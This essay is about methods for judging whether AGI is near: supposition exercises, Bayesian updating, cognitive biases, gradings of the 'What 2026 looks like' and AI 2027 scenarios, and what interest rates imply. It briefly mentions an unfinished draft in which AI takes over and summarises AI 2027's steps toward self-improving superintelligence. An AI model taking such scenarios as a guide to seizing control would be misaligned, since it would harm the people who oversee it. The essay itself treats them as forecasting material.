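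In 2021, someone on an online forum asked readers to imagine that ten years had passed, that AGI had arrived, and that they were explaining why it had obviously been just around the corner. The questioner wanted to know which signs they could already see, and which they would expect over the next ten years if the story were true. At least one reader answered with a history written as if from the future.

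In 2022 a grant-maker proposed nearcasting, a version of the exercise for planning how to help the development of AI go well. The planner assumes that transformative AI, meaning AI that could dramatically speed up science and technology, arrives in a world otherwise much like today's, and then asks what people should do. The grant-maker's scenario has an imaginary company, Magma, that can probably build such a system within a year and can delay releasing it by 6 to 24 months for safety. If transformative AI does arrive very soon, these assumptions will be roughly right, and there will be little time left to think. Planners can also repeat the exercise every few years and learn from how their conclusions change.

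The name "nearcasting" comes from nowcasting, which estimates such things as who would win an election held today. One reader objected that nowcasters have a record of success and get decent feedback, while nearcasters get very little, and suggested "scenario planning absent radical transformations analysis", or SPARTA, instead. The objection is fair, because anyone who mistakes a nearcast for a forecast will trust it too much. The grant-maker expected any nearcast to look "pretty silly" in some respects in hindsight.

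### The four steps

Put together, these versions suggest the following procedure.

1. Fix a definition of AGI and a date.
2. Work out what must already be true, or become true in time, for AGI to arrive by that date, and what would follow once it had arrived.
3. Mark each result as contradictory, implausible, plausible or irrelevant. A result is irrelevant if we would expect it just as much without AGI.
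4. Trace each contradictory or implausible result to the premise that produced it.

A weak definition of AGI makes the exercise pointless. Forrester's lowest grade of AGI, for example, already exists, so nothing new follows from supposing that it will exist in 2028. The table gives some results of supposing that AGI arrives by the end of 2028.

| Result | Mark | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|
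| A program solves the halting problem | Contradictory | A definition of AGI as a machine that can solve any problem |
| Someone maps every synapse in a human brain by 2028 | Implausible | The premise that an AGI must be a copied brain |
| Some machine keeps what it learns for months | Plausible | The requirement that an AGI can learn new tasks |
| Many offices use chatbots in 2028 | Irrelevant | Present trends, with or without AGI |

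Step 4 takes the most judgment. If the supposition and a further premise together imply something false, at least one of them is false, but logic alone does not determine which. In the brain map example, the further premise is weaker, because engineers might build an AGI without copying a brain. If a false result followed from the definition and the date alone, we would have to give up the date.

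The grant-maker's scenario is an example of this step. If transformative AI is a year away and the world still looks much as it does today, the change must be extremely fast. The grant-maker thought the real change would probably be less abrupt, and attributed the scenario's abruptness to the assumption that little else changes beforehand. The grant-maker still considered the scenario worth studying, partly because a short, decisive period is easier to picture than a long series of small changes.

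### Adding a supposition to what we believe

Step 2 calls for judgments of the form "if AGI arrives by 2028, then...". Many philosophers explain such judgments with an idea from a footnote by the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Ramsey wrote that when two people argue about whether q is true if p is, and neither knows whether p is true, they are "adding p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and arguing about q on that basis (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals*).

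The philosopher Robert Stalnaker later turned this into a procedure, now called the Ramsey test. *The Ramsey Test Revisited*, by Lindström and Rabinowicz, quotes his three instructions. You first add the "if" part to your beliefs, then adjust your other beliefs as far as consistency requires, and finally consider whether the "then" part is true.

Supposing that AGI is near can require different adjustments from different people. Someone who believes that language models cannot lead to AGI has to suppose that researchers will find another method and make it work within about two years. Someone who believes they can may have to change very little. Comparing their adjustments will show the two what they really disagree about.

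People can also suppose something in two ways, which Lindström and Rabinowicz illustrate with President Kennedy's assassination. People who believe that Lee Harvey Oswald killed Kennedy can accept "If Oswald did not kill Kennedy, then someone else did", because somebody certainly did. But they may well reject "If Oswald had not killed Kennedy, then someone else would have". In the first case they imagine learning something about the actual world, and in the second they imagine a different world.

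If we learned today that AGI would arrive in 2028, we would infer that some laboratory was further ahead than it seemed. We can infer nothing about the laboratories if we only imagine that someone hands an AGI to the world as it is now. The forum question of 2021 requires the first kind of supposition, because it is about signs that people could already see. Nearcasting is closer to the second because it holds most of the world fixed, which makes it better suited to planning than to judging whether AGI is near.

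The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proved that the Ramsey test conflicts with keeping every belief that the supposition does not contradict. An example adapted from Lindström and Rabinowicz shows why. Anna believes that it is raining in Uppsala and has no opinion about Lund. Björn believes that it is snowing in Lund and has no opinion about Uppsala. Carla believes everything that either of them believes. All three suppose that at least one of these weather reports is false.

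The supposition does not contradict anything Anna believes, so she accepts "if at least one report is false, it is raining in Uppsala". Björn similarly accepts "if at least one report is false, it is snowing in Lund". Carla shares both beliefs. If she makes the supposition, she must therefore believe that both reports are true and that at least one is false.

One solution is to let a supposition weaken beliefs that it does not contradict. Lindström and Rabinowicz describe a district attorney who believes a suspect is guilty, then finds evidence that makes this less likely without proving the suspect innocent. Similarly, robots could still be clumsy in 2028 even if AGI has arrived by then, but if we suppose that it has, we should be less sure that robots will still be clumsy.

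Ramsey added that for someone who is sure that p is false, the question makes sense only as a question about what follows from certain laws or hypotheses. People who think mathematics rules out AGI are in this position. They cannot sensibly discuss how likely a recession would be if AGI arrived. But they can try to derive a contradiction from the supposition that it arrives, and their opponents can then look for a false premise.

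### How much a missing sign should count

Few results of the exercise are certain or impossible, so we also need a way to handle degrees of belief. The usual one is Bayes' rule. Let N be the claim that AGI is near, and S a sign that we would expect to see if it were. If we look for S and do not find it, our new belief in N should be

P(N | no S) = P(no S | N) × P(N) / [P(no S | N) × P(N) + P(no S | not N) × P(not N)]

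The vertical bar means "given". The top line is the probability that AGI is near and the sign is missing, and the part in square brackets is the total probability that the sign is missing.

Suppose that our belief in near AGI is 30%, and that the sign has an 80% chance of appearing if AGI is near. It is therefore missing 20% of the time even if AGI is near. If the sign would have only a 20% chance of appearing otherwise, then its absence lowers our belief to about 10%:

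(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.06 / 0.62 ≈ 0.10

If it would have a 70% chance of appearing otherwise, our belief falls only to about 22%:

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.06 / 0.27 ≈ 0.22

The two calculations use the same probability of seeing the sign if AGI is near, but different probabilities of seeing it if AGI is not near. People who argue "if AGI were near we would see this, and we don't" usually estimate only the first probability, but they need both.

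Finding the sign would have raised our belief to 63% in the first case and 33% in the second. If the sign were equally likely whether or not AGI is near, either result would leave our belief at 30%, which is why such results count as irrelevant in step 3.

Several missing signs are stronger evidence than one only if they are independent. If three independent signs of the weaker kind were missing, our belief would fall from 30% to 11%. If all three were missing for the same reason, such as a shortage of chips, they would be little more evidence than one, and our belief should fall only to about 22%.

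### A test from 2018

In late 2018 a writer on another online forum argued against the view that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving within ten years. If AGI were that close, the writer would have expected to see ground-breaking progress all the time, such as a program that plays many games well after training on only one. Some people thought AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in March 2016 was such a breakthrough, but nothing comparable seemed to have happened since. The writer put the probability of AGI within ten years at no more than 1 to 2%.

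The writer had other reasons too, including the calm of the financial markets. If the lack of breakthroughs had been the only reason, lowering the probability from 10% to 2% would have required that lack to be about five times as likely without near AGI as with it. Lowering it to 1% would have required it to be eleven times as likely. That is a lot to infer from two or three years without breakthroughs, before a ten-year period had begun. If AGI arrives in 2028, we should expect frequent breakthroughs in 2027, but not necessarily in 2017.

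The writer anticipated this reply and answered that well-funded technologies usually improve smoothly, as the top speed of cars did. But people may notice the improvement only when it passes some threshold, such as beating a champion, so a technology can improve steadily for years without a result that anyone calls a breakthrough.

The writer also rejected the idea that AGI deserves 10% just because nobody knows when it will come. If we gave each of 20 independent dramatic events, such as a financial collapse or a nuclear catastrophe, a 10% chance of happening in the next ten years, the chance of at least one would be 88% (1 − 0.9^20). This is a good reason not to pick any starting probability by default, including the 30% in the example above. But the right figure for AGI could still be 10% or more, since there may be better evidence for AGI than for the other events.

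The ten years are not over, so the forecast may still prove right. But the sign that was missing in 2018 has since appeared. In 2026 one AI model mastered unfamiliar games without instructions, another disproved a geometry conjecture Erdős made in 1946, and Claude helped produce the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who still accepts the reasoning of 2018 should count these results as evidence that AGI is near. Anyone who thinks they are the wrong sort of breakthrough should say in advance which sort would count.

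### Imagining an outcome makes it seem likelier

Supposing that AGI is near can also distort people's estimates of how near it is. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, trace the evidence for this kind of distortion to an experiment that Ross and three colleagues published in 1977. Participants read detailed case histories of psychiatric patients and then explained why a patient might later have done something specific, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical, but afterwards they thought the patient was more likely to really do it.

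Imagining an outcome can make people think it more likely, even if they don't explain how it would come about. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, had 97 students imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought Carter more likely to win than did those who imagined a Ford victory. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a successful college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the effect did not appear in their predictions of the team's season results. In both experiments, students who also explained the outcome gave the same answers as those who only imagined it.

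Carroll thought that people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can picture it. *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review of such studies, proposes instead that while people treat a hypothesis as true, they look for evidence that fits it and neglect how well the same evidence fits the alternatives. This account is more worrying for the supposition exercise because it implies that any task that requires people to treat a hypothesis as true, as the exercise does, can make them more confident of it.

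The effect can also last. Hirt and Markman cite a study in which people who explained why a theory might be true were still more confident of it a week later. Results from students guessing about elections and football may not apply to researchers thinking about AGI. But someone who finds AGI more likely after supposing it is near should be able to name the evidence that changed their mind.

People may also overestimate the conditional probabilities that go into Bayes' rule. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) proposed that people overestimate how likely an outcome is under a stated condition, even if nobody asks them to imagine or explain the outcome. One of their examples is the chance that oil will cost more than $85 a barrel if Iran stops supplying crude.

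This second error can make AGI seem less likely than it should. In the first calculation above, a sign that had an 80% chance of appearing if AGI was near did not appear, and belief fell from 30% to 10%. If the true chance was only 50%, belief should have fallen only to 21%. Someone who overestimates how visible the approach of AGI would be will therefore lower their belief too far when they don't see it.

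Explaining a second outcome can reduce the bias. Earlier experimenters had asked people to explain the opposite outcome. Hirt and Markman found in two experiments that other alternatives also worked, because people who had explained two outcomes went on to consider more unprompted. In a third experiment, the effect depended on how plausible the alternative seemed. Someone who has supposed that AGI arrives in 2028 could therefore next suppose that it arrives in 2045, or that progress stalls because companies run out of money, if they find that alternative plausible.

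### Detail makes a story more convincing and less probable

A story about the future is usually more convincing if it includes names, dates and causes, but adding them can't make it more probable. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call the principle behind this the conjunction rule:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Whenever A and B are both true, A is true, so the combination cannot be more likely than A alone. People who judge a combination more likely than one of its parts commit the conjunction fallacy.

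For example, suppose AGI has a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. If it arrives by then, there is a 25% chance that a Chinese company builds it first, and if so, a 40% chance that the company uses a method nobody has published yet. The probability of the whole story is 0.3 × 0.25 × 0.4, or 3%, though a reader might well find the story more believable than the bare claim that AGI will arrive by the end of 2028.

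Professional forecasters also make this mistake. The online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* describes an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman with 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and that the same suspension would occur. The second group gave higher estimates, even though its event could happen only if the first group's did.

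One defence of the analysts is that each saw only one statement, and the mention of Poland gave the second group a possible cause that the first may not have considered. On this view, the first group lacked imagination and the second made no error of logic. The two sets of estimates still cannot both be right, but the defence shows that a detailed story can be useful for reminding people of ways an event could happen.

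The defence does not apply to another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, in which people could win $25 by betting on a sequence of colours. One sequence was made by adding a colour to the front of another, so the longer sequence could win only if the shorter one did. Many people still bet on the longer one.

In *Burdensome Details*, another online essay, the writer interrupts a futurist's scenario to ask how anyone knows that the country in it will be China. People who suppose that AGI is near can ask the same about each detail they add. If a conclusion follows whichever country builds the AGI, they should leave the country out. If it follows only for China, they should multiply its probability by the chance that China builds AGI first.

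### Explaining an event as if it had already happened

Writing a history from a future with AGI is a form of prospective hindsight, which means imagining that an event has already happened and explaining why. Managers use the same idea in a "premortem", where a team assumes its project has failed and lists the causes. Supporters of the technique believe people think of more reasons, and more specific ones, when they treat an outcome as settled.

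That belief is compatible with the experiments on imagining and explaining, because it concerns how many reasons people find, and the experiments measured how likely people thought the outcome was. But if people judge an outcome by how easily they can think of reasons for it, a technique that supplies more reasons will also make them more confident in the outcome. Prospective hindsight is therefore useful for finding signs and premises to check, but it is a poor way to estimate when AGI will arrive.

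A fairer version would include a second history, written in January 2029, explaining why it had been obvious that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2028. The two histories should be about equally detailed, because otherwise the more detailed one may seem more likely just because it is more vivid. Comparing them also helps people estimate how likely a sign would be if AGI were not near, a probability they tend to forget. For instance, if record spending on chips fits both histories equally well, it is not evidence for either.

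## Case one: histories written from a future with AGI

One reader answered the 2021 forum question with a history dated 12 July 2031. Its narrator says that AGI arrived in 2023 and that it is "blatantly obvious" people should have seen it coming in 2021. AGI did not arrive in 2023, and another reader had already found a weak point in the story by working out what the scenario would cost.

### AGI by 2023

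The writer thought that researchers in 2021 already had every ingredient of general intelligence and only needed bigger networks. The usual measure of size is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. GPT had 117 million in 2018, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. The writer counted a parameter as roughly one synapse, which made GPT-3 about the size of a mouse's brain. In the story, this growth continues, and networks reach 100 trillion parameters, the scale of a human brain, by 2022. A network ten times larger becomes the first AGI in 2023, but safety concerns keep it from having much effect on the world until 2025.

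The other reader estimated how much computing these networks would need:

1. A network with 100 trillion parameters is roughly 1,000 times the size of GPT-3.
2. Larger networks also need longer training, in this case about 100 times longer. Training would therefore take 1,000 × 100 = 10^5 times as much computing as GPT-3 did.
3. The larger network of 2023 would need about 10^6 times as much.
4. GPT-3 had cost millions of dollars to train, so the AGI would cost trillions.
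5. If cheaper computing and better methods cut the cost by a factor of 1,000, the bill would still be about $10 billion.

The reader doubted that costs would fall nearly that fast, that anyone would spend $10 billion on one network in 2023, or that anyone could build a large enough computer in time.

The implausible cost comes from assuming that networks would keep growing ten- to a hundredfold every year. The writer supported this with a figure of 32 trillion parameters for 2021, but that was the size of network that new software could handle, and nobody had trained one that large. The calculation does not count against AGI by 2031, which is all that readers were asked to suppose, because the writer added the date of 2023.

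The writer thought the story was most likely to fail at the step from prediction to strategy. In the story, people run a predictive network in reverse to find the conditions that would produce a result they want. But a strategist also has to decide where to search, put actions in the right order and deal with a world that reacts. The dates failed first instead, because of money and computing. Models have since become much better at strategy and can now work out unfamiliar games, but size alone was not enough. Companies also rewarded them for successful attempts at tasks.

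### What Kokotajlo expected of 2022 to 2026

In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, published *What 2026 looks like*. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote a history of 2023 supposing the first was true, and continued this way to 2026. He wanted to avoid the usual practice of choosing an ending and arranging events to reach it. The table compares his main claims with what happened.

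| Year | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies turn language models into chatbots that are fun but erratic | Right |
| 2023 | Training the largest models costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and revenue covers this within about a year | Largely right |
| 2024 | Companies refine their models instead of building much bigger ones | Partly right |
| 2024 | The chip shortage eases, excitement about AI fades, and AI propaganda spreads widely | Mostly wrong |
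| 2025 | AI plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, as well as experts | Happened in 2022, with opponents who did not know they faced an AI |
| 2025 | Companies make models work longer before answering | Right |
| 2026 | AI assistants do serious economic work, and hundreds of millions of people use chatbots | Right about assistants, too low for users |
| 2026 | The internet splits into territories with separate political censorship | Wrong |

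*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 claims about the first three years. By its yearly counts, 19 were right, 9 were ambiguous or partly right, and 7 were wrong. The share that was fully right fell from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024. The grader spent only about an hour grading and relied mostly on intuition, so the figures are rough. But we would expect a decline when each year's predictions build on guesses about the year before. The grader also had the impression that Kokotajlo was more accurate about technology than about society.

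The wrong claims were mostly details. Kokotajlo expected companies to produce agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, by training language models on games. Companies mostly used programming, mathematics and web research instead. He told Collier in an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), that he should have done more rough calculations about the business side. Processing video is expensive, and an assistant that plays games with its user would bring in little extra money. He predicted that programs that predict text would lead to chatbots, then to models that write notes to themselves, and then to agents. This central sequence happened roughly on time, though he admitted that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

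The propaganda forecast was a bigger mistake, because much of the story's politics depends on it. Kokotajlo now thinks he was probably wrong, though he says nobody has good data on how much covert AI propaganda there is. AGI could arrive without a divided internet, so the mistake does not affect the case for AGI.

The story stops before AGI arrives. Kokotajlo later said that when he wrote it, he thought AGI was about as likely to come before 2029 as after. In his unfinished draft for 2027, AI takes over. He suspected that many readers who expected AGI to be at least 20 years away had found the published part plausible without noticing that it led towards AGI. If they thought such a 2026 was likely even if AGI wasn't coming soon, seeing it happen should hardly change their minds. Kokotajlo thinks they hadn't considered it carefully, because the AIs in the story already have weak forms of the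 abilities they would need to speed up AI research. He asked readers to name an ability that was missing, and a doubter today could name learning that lasts for months.

Kokotajlo had mentioned that AGI might lead to a Dyson swarm, a vast cloud of solar collectors around the sun, by 2028 or 2029. One reader was 99.9999% confident that this would not happen within eight years. Kokotajlo replied that self-replicating machines could multiply fast enough. Even if the reader is right, that is no reason to doubt AGI, because a machine can match people at cognitive tasks without building a Dyson swarm.

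### From coding agents to superintelligence

Kokotajlo finally wrote the missing part with four co-authors. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, might use AI to improve AI:

1. In mid-2025, agents that can use a computer appear but are unreliable. Specialised coding agents sometimes save programmers hours or days.
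2. In late 2025, OpenBrain trains Agent-1, a model that is especially good at helping with AI research.
3. In early 2026, Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's research on algorithms 50% faster.
4. In January 2027, a new model called Agent-2, which never stops training, makes this research three times as fast.
5. During 2027, each generation of AI helps to build a better one. The AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating all people at all tasks, which is superintelligence.

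The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, calls the speed-up in steps 3 and 4 a progress multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier applies only to better algorithms, which the group credits with about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power.

The multiplier includes the time researchers spend waiting for experiments, so it rises by less than coding speed does. If programming takes up a third of a research project and AI makes programming twice as fast, the project takes 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6 as long as before, and the multiplier is only 1.2. Even a huge multiplier does not mean unlimited progress. If human researchers would run out of improvements after five to ten years, AIs working 100 times as fast would run out after 18 to 37 days.

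The first three steps mostly continue existing trends. The fifth, which is the central claim, is much less certain. The group acknowledged that the change could plausibly be about five times slower or faster.

### Why a step-by-step story tends to run early

Kokotajlo and colleagues chose 2027 because it was their most likely single year for AGI when they published. Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later. Co-author Eli Lifland said in an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

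One reader argued that choosing the most likely next event at every step makes a story move too fast. Suppose a project has ten independent stages, and each has a 60% chance of taking two months and a 40% chance of taking six. A writer who picks the more likely duration every time will finish the story in 20 months. But the chance that all ten stages go that quickly is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The most likely number of slow stages is four, which makes the total 36 months.

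A co-author answered that the scenario was faster than the team's median forecasts but close to the dates most of them thought most likely. That answers the charge that they misrepresented their views, but their forecasts could still be too early for the reason the reader gave. Another reviewer called the scenario unrealistically smooth, because real years contain wars, scandals and new laws. The reviewer saw no easy remedy, because adding any particular war would make the story less probable.

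### Progress at 65% of the predicted pace

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario with reality. They estimated that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised this to about 75%. The scenario was written in April 2025, and its takeoff, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence, occupies the whole of 2027. The takeoff therefore begins about 21 months after publication and ends after about 33. At 65% of the pace, these become

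21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months and 33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months,

which puts the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power to grow more slowly in future, and this moved their estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The results behind this average vary widely. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark whose faults OpenAI later exposed, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. The AI Futures Project also found that the leading American companies were at most about two months apart, whereas in the scenario OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months. A reviewer objected to the single leader as soon as the scenario came out. This mistake affects the story's account of international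 rivalry more than its account of how AI could speed up AI research.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside assessment from that autumn, is more generous. It concludes that the predictions for August had come true by the end of September, which it describes as a delay of only one month. But August was just five months after publication, so taking six months means progress ran at about 83% of the predicted pace. These were also the easiest predictions to get right.

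One prediction held only briefly. In the scenario's early 2026, Agent-1 is bad at video games it has not played before. That was still true of the best models in March, but by November they had mastered the games in ARC-AGI-3.

The most serious criticism of the grading was that it gave too little weight to the most important prediction, the speed-up of AI research. A critic pointed out that, by the team's own estimate, the speed-up was only 17% of what they had predicted for that point. The critic said the 65% came mostly from benchmark scores and data centres, which are weak evidence of what AI can do in practice.

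The AI Futures Project replied that its starting point had been wrong. After the scenario came out, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published an experiment in which experienced programmers took longer over their work when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. The AI Futures Project therefore lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025, and the speed-up at the end of that year was about what it had originally assumed for the beginning. This explains the low score and shows some progress, but it also means that in early 2026 there was little evidence for the feedback that superintelligence depends on in the story.

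### The curve behind the dates

Critics also attacked the model the team had used to estimate when AI would automate coding. The model relied on METR's measurements of time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of programming task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the AI can complete at a given success rate. The team extended the upward trend until it reached a level that might correspond to a fully automated programmer.

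The result depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Suppose that time horizons double in six months and that each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + ... = 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months.

The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon after five years, however short the tasks were at the start. If every doubling instead takes six months, the time horizon after five years is about 1,000 times as long (2^10) but still finite. Critics objected that a few years of data were hardly enough to tell which curve is right, so the modellers' choice of curve largely determined the date.

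Lifland and Kokotajlo admitted that a graph they had shared also contained an error. By February 2026, time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph. The error made the model's forecast look less accurate than it was, though growth that matches a curve early on may not keep following it.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded much of the criticism. They wrote that the method "has huge weaknesses", since nobody knows what time horizon would amount to automated coding, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. They expect uplift minus one to double, so an uplift of 2 would become 3 after one doubling and 5 after two. Uplift is easier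 to relate to real work than a time horizon, but they still have to guess how much of it full automation would require.

### The revision of November 2026

The team shifted its forecasts to later dates in 2025 and then back to earlier ones. In February 2026 Kokotajlo's median forecast for full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. By April Kokotajlo had moved his to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

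A larger change followed in November, when METR published an investigation of AI research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's main finding that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic had redacted parts of the report. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI.

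METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the doubling, AI alone has made progress 2^0.8, or about 1.7, times as fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses this figure, which puts reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The same calculation for the ends of METR's range gives 1.2 and 2.4, so AI's contribution could be much smaller or larger.

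Lifland and colleagues now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

This is the strongest evidence so far for the central claim of *AI 2027*, because it concerns the speed of AI research itself. It is also a failure of the team's model, because less than three months earlier even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. A miss that large is a reason to trust the model's next dates less, although progress was faster than it predicted, not slower.

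Simpler methods mostly agree with the new forecast. Extending recent trends gives dates between July 2027 and mid-2028 for the superhuman researcher. But several of these methods use what companies or their staff report about their own work, and METR's earlier experiment is a reason for caution about such reports. The link from faster research to superintelligence is also untested. AI could make research twice as fast and then run short of computing power for experiments, or of ideas that are easy to find.

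### Preparing for a scenario without relying on its date

In 2026 RAND, which had hired Dreyfus in 1964, published *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of AGI forecasting that language models largely drafted under human direction. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use forecasts to organise scenarios rather than as dates to plan around. They think governments should prepare for the early arrival of AGI as defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. Like nearcasting, this helps with preparation but not with judging whether AGI is near.

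Sarma and colleagues also say the forecasts' reliability is hard to judge. Nobody has a record of AGI forecasts that have come due, so nobody can check whether events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. They recommend that independent experts test the influential models. The gradings of Kokotajlo's two scenarios are a useful start, but he and his colleagues did much of the grading themselves. People are also more likely to remember a scenario that came true. The forum history from the same year used the same trend in network size but did much worse.

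Kokotajlo values scenarios mainly because writing out each step can show that a future is more or less plausible than it seemed. He told Collier that some stories have plot holes the writer cannot fix. In the forum history, the plot hole was a $10 billion bill. Nobody has found a comparable impossibility in *AI 2027*, and the strongest objections to it are about how quickly each step leads to the next.

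Sarma and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which events should prompt planners to reconsider a long timeline. Their examples include an AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, and the automation of more than half of AI research. Someone who expects AGI only after 2050 could adopt the same triggers, or name others before the results come in.

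## Case two: interest rates, growth and work

People who doubt that AGI is near often look for signs of it in the economy and find none. 80,000 Hours (2025), a careers organisation that itself thinks AGI could arrive by 2030, sums up their argument by asking, if AGI were just around the corner, "wouldn't we be seeing clearer signs?" Investors do not seem to expect a massive disruption, and governments are not rushing to redesign their institutions. The strength of this argument depends on how likely it is that such signs would be missing even if AGI were near.

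### Why growth or extinction should raise interest rates

The most exact version of the argument uses real interest rates, which are interest rates minus expected inflation. Economists connect them to growth by the Ramsey rule, named after the same Frank Ramsey whose footnote led to the Ramsey test:

r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the expected growth of consumption. The number ρ measures how much people prefer having things sooner, and θ measures how much they dislike being poor in one year and rich in another.

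To derive the rule, suppose that someone consumes c₀ this year and c₁ next year, and that an extra pound is worth c^(−θ) to a person who consumes c. If θ is 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. Lending a pound costs this person c₀^(−θ) now. Next year they get back 1 + r pounds, each worth c₁^(−θ), and they discount the total by 1 + ρ because they have to wait. They will go on lending or borrowing until the cost equals the benefit:

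c₀^(−θ) = (1 + r) × c₁^(−θ) / (1 + ρ)

Since c₁ is c₀ × (1 + g), it follows that 1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^θ, which is approximately the Ramsey rule. If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. People who expect to be far richer soon would rather borrow than save, so lenders can charge high interest rates.

Expecting extinction also raises interest rates. If there is a probability m that everyone will be dead next year, the expected benefit of lending falls to 1 − m times what it would otherwise be, and the interest rate has to rise to compensate. With growth of 2% and a 10% risk of extinction, the real rate should be about 14.5%. A disaster that left survivors poorer could lower rates instead, because people would save to prepare for it.

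Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this reasoning to AI in a January 2023 online essay, which they expanded that November into *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. They define transformative AI as technology that either raises world growth above 30% a year or kills everyone. In data from four countries, higher real interest rates were associated with faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. Nobody has comparable data on extinction, so they rely on studies of individuals. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, for instance, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

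### What bond yields imply about AGI

Chow and colleagues also calculated how much various forecasts should add to the real rate on 30-year loans. They assumed that transformative AI had a 15% chance of causing extinction and would otherwise produce growth of 30% a year.

| Chance of transformative AI | Addition to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
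| 45% by 2043 | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

The actual 30-year rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors thought transformative AI was very unlikely within ten years.

Real rates have risen a good deal since then. The American government sold 30-year inflation-linked bonds in August 2026 at a real yield of 2.973%, the highest in nearly 25 years (Enna 2026, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*). The 10-year real yield was 2.90% on 4 December, up from 1.85% a year earlier (Vizer 2026, *10-Year Treasury Yield History*). These rates are high by recent standards but far below what a 50% chance of transformative AI within five years should produce.

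They are less of a problem for someone who thinks AGI has a small chance of arriving soon. Suppose that AGI either arrives at the end of 2028 and raises growth to 30% at once, or has no effect on growth for ten years. Using the same values of ρ and θ, a ten-year loan made at the end of 2026 should pay 3% a year if investors are sure that AGI is not coming. If they are sure that it is, the loan should pay

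(2 × 3% + 8 × 31%) / 10 = 25.4%.

Investors who are unsure whether AGI is coming should average the loan's value in each case, not the interest rates. With continuous compounding, a promise of £100 in ten years is worth £74.08 today at 3%, the rate without AGI, and £7.89 at 25.4%, the rate with it. If AGI has a 10% chance, the promise is worth £67.46, equivalent to a rate of 3.9%. A 50% chance would give a rate of 8.9%. A 10% chance of explosive growth from 2029 therefore adds only about 0.9 percentage points, slightly less than the rise in the 10-year real yield over the past year.

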